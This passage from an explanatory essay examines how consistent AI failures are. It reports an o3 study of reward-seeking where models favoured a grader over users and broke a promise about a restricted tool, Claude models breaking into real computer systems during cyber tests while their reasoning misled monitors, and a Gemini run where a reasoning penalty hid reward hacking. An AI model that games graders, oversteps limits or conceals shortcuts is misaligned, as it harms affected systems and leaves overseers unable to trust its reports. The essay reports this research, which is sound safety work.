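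Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made models believe that the grader and someone else wanted opposite things:

1. They chose two ways of writing the same piece of code, such as a loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension.
2. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the developer's leadership prefers loops.
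3. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

Suppose the copy that thinks the grader likes comprehensions uses them 80% of the time, and the other copy 30%. The difference of 50 percentage points is the "grader gap". A model that followed the leadership's preference instead of the grader's would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

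The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early stages to late ones. The gaps stayed small when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version of o3 behaved honestly depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version was much less affected. In a simpler example, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

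The method seems to measure what it is meant to. When researchers at Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading, its average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. But the o3 versions were not the ones OpenAI released, and the study doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Someone who knows what a reward-seeking model predicts the grader will reward can anticipate its answers quite well. Someone who knows only what the user asked for would expect an odd number and be wrong, probably in the same way each time. The model's behavior is closer to the consistent failure that Hägele and colleagues worried about than to a "hot mess" of incoherent errors.

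### Reckless pursuit of a test task

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, since they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. The models' reasoning was also biased, as they tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. The harm was a side effect of trying to finish an exercise, roughly what one would expect from an agent with a narrow objective.

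To find out how consistent this behavior was, the researchers restarted models partway through the incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them. The models differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 generally carried on even when the edits made it clearer that it was not in a simulation. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
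- An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. In most of the reruns it continued, so stopping may have been luck.

Anyone who saw only the original run of the research model would have thought it more cautious than it was. A single run is poor evidence about a system whose behavior varies this much.

Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents as a simulated test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. We can apply the formula for error to these rates. Count a harmful action as 1 and its absence as 0, with 0 as the target. If a model acts harmfully with probability p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p × (1 − p):

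| Model | Harmful actions | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The newer models are safer, and their failures are less consistent. In a case this simple, error-incoherence is 1 minus the failure rate, so it rises as failures become rarer. High error-incoherence does not show that the remaining failures are harmless accidents, because a model could pursue the same bad plan every time it failed.

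Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven runs. It expects such behavior to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. But its pre-release tests had not revealed the problem, because none combined conflicting evidence about whether the systems were real with a task that had no permitted solution. Someone predicting the model's behavior from ordinary conversations would have been badly wrong about these runs, despite being right in nearly every other case.

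The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but other copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real when they saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier parts of the task. Some of Anthropic's automatic monitors would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

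### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A model's reasoning can become even less informative if training rewards or penalizes its content. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

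*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with hacking, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only its reasoning would probably have thought that the penalty was working.

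If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46.

The penalty was a narrow objective because it counted only the shortcuts the model wrote about. A model can lower such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and mentioning fewer may be easier to learn. Much the same happens when a company punishes staff for reporting accidents.

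This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts. According to Dragan and Popa, the case illustrates why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

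### People, language models and an idealised optimiser

Nobody has tested people and language models on all of these tasks together, so any comparison is rough. People are inconsistent too, as Leland and Grafman found when they asked the same question twice. But a person who is inconsistent about money will usually still consistently refuse to break into a stranger's house, and other people can predict this by imagining themselves in the same position. The same method would have led them to expect Mythos 5 to stop once there were strong signs that its targets were real.

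Language models fall between people and the sand-counter. Much of their everyday behavior is easy to anticipate because they have picked up many human standards, but small changes in wording can still alter their choices in preference tests. Training by reward can also make them pursue a score in ways that few people would. The last row of the table describes an agent that plans perfectly for one narrow goal. No such agent exists, so that row is based on theory rather than experiments.

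| | Actions | Results | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Fairly predictable in simple or familiar situations, including many of their errors | Hard to predict years ahead, because they depend on luck and other people | Often inconsistent, but shared feelings and habits rule out many harmful shortcuts |
| Language models | Often predictable in ordinary use, less so when the wording changes or the task is long | Predictable on tasks like those in earlier tests, much less so in new situations | Inconsistent on many hard questions, more consistent when training rewards the wrong thing |
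| Idealised narrow optimiser | Hard to predict for anyone who plans less well than it does | A high score on its objective is predictable if the goal is achievable | Consistent neglect of whatever the objective leaves out, in ways that are hard to foresee |
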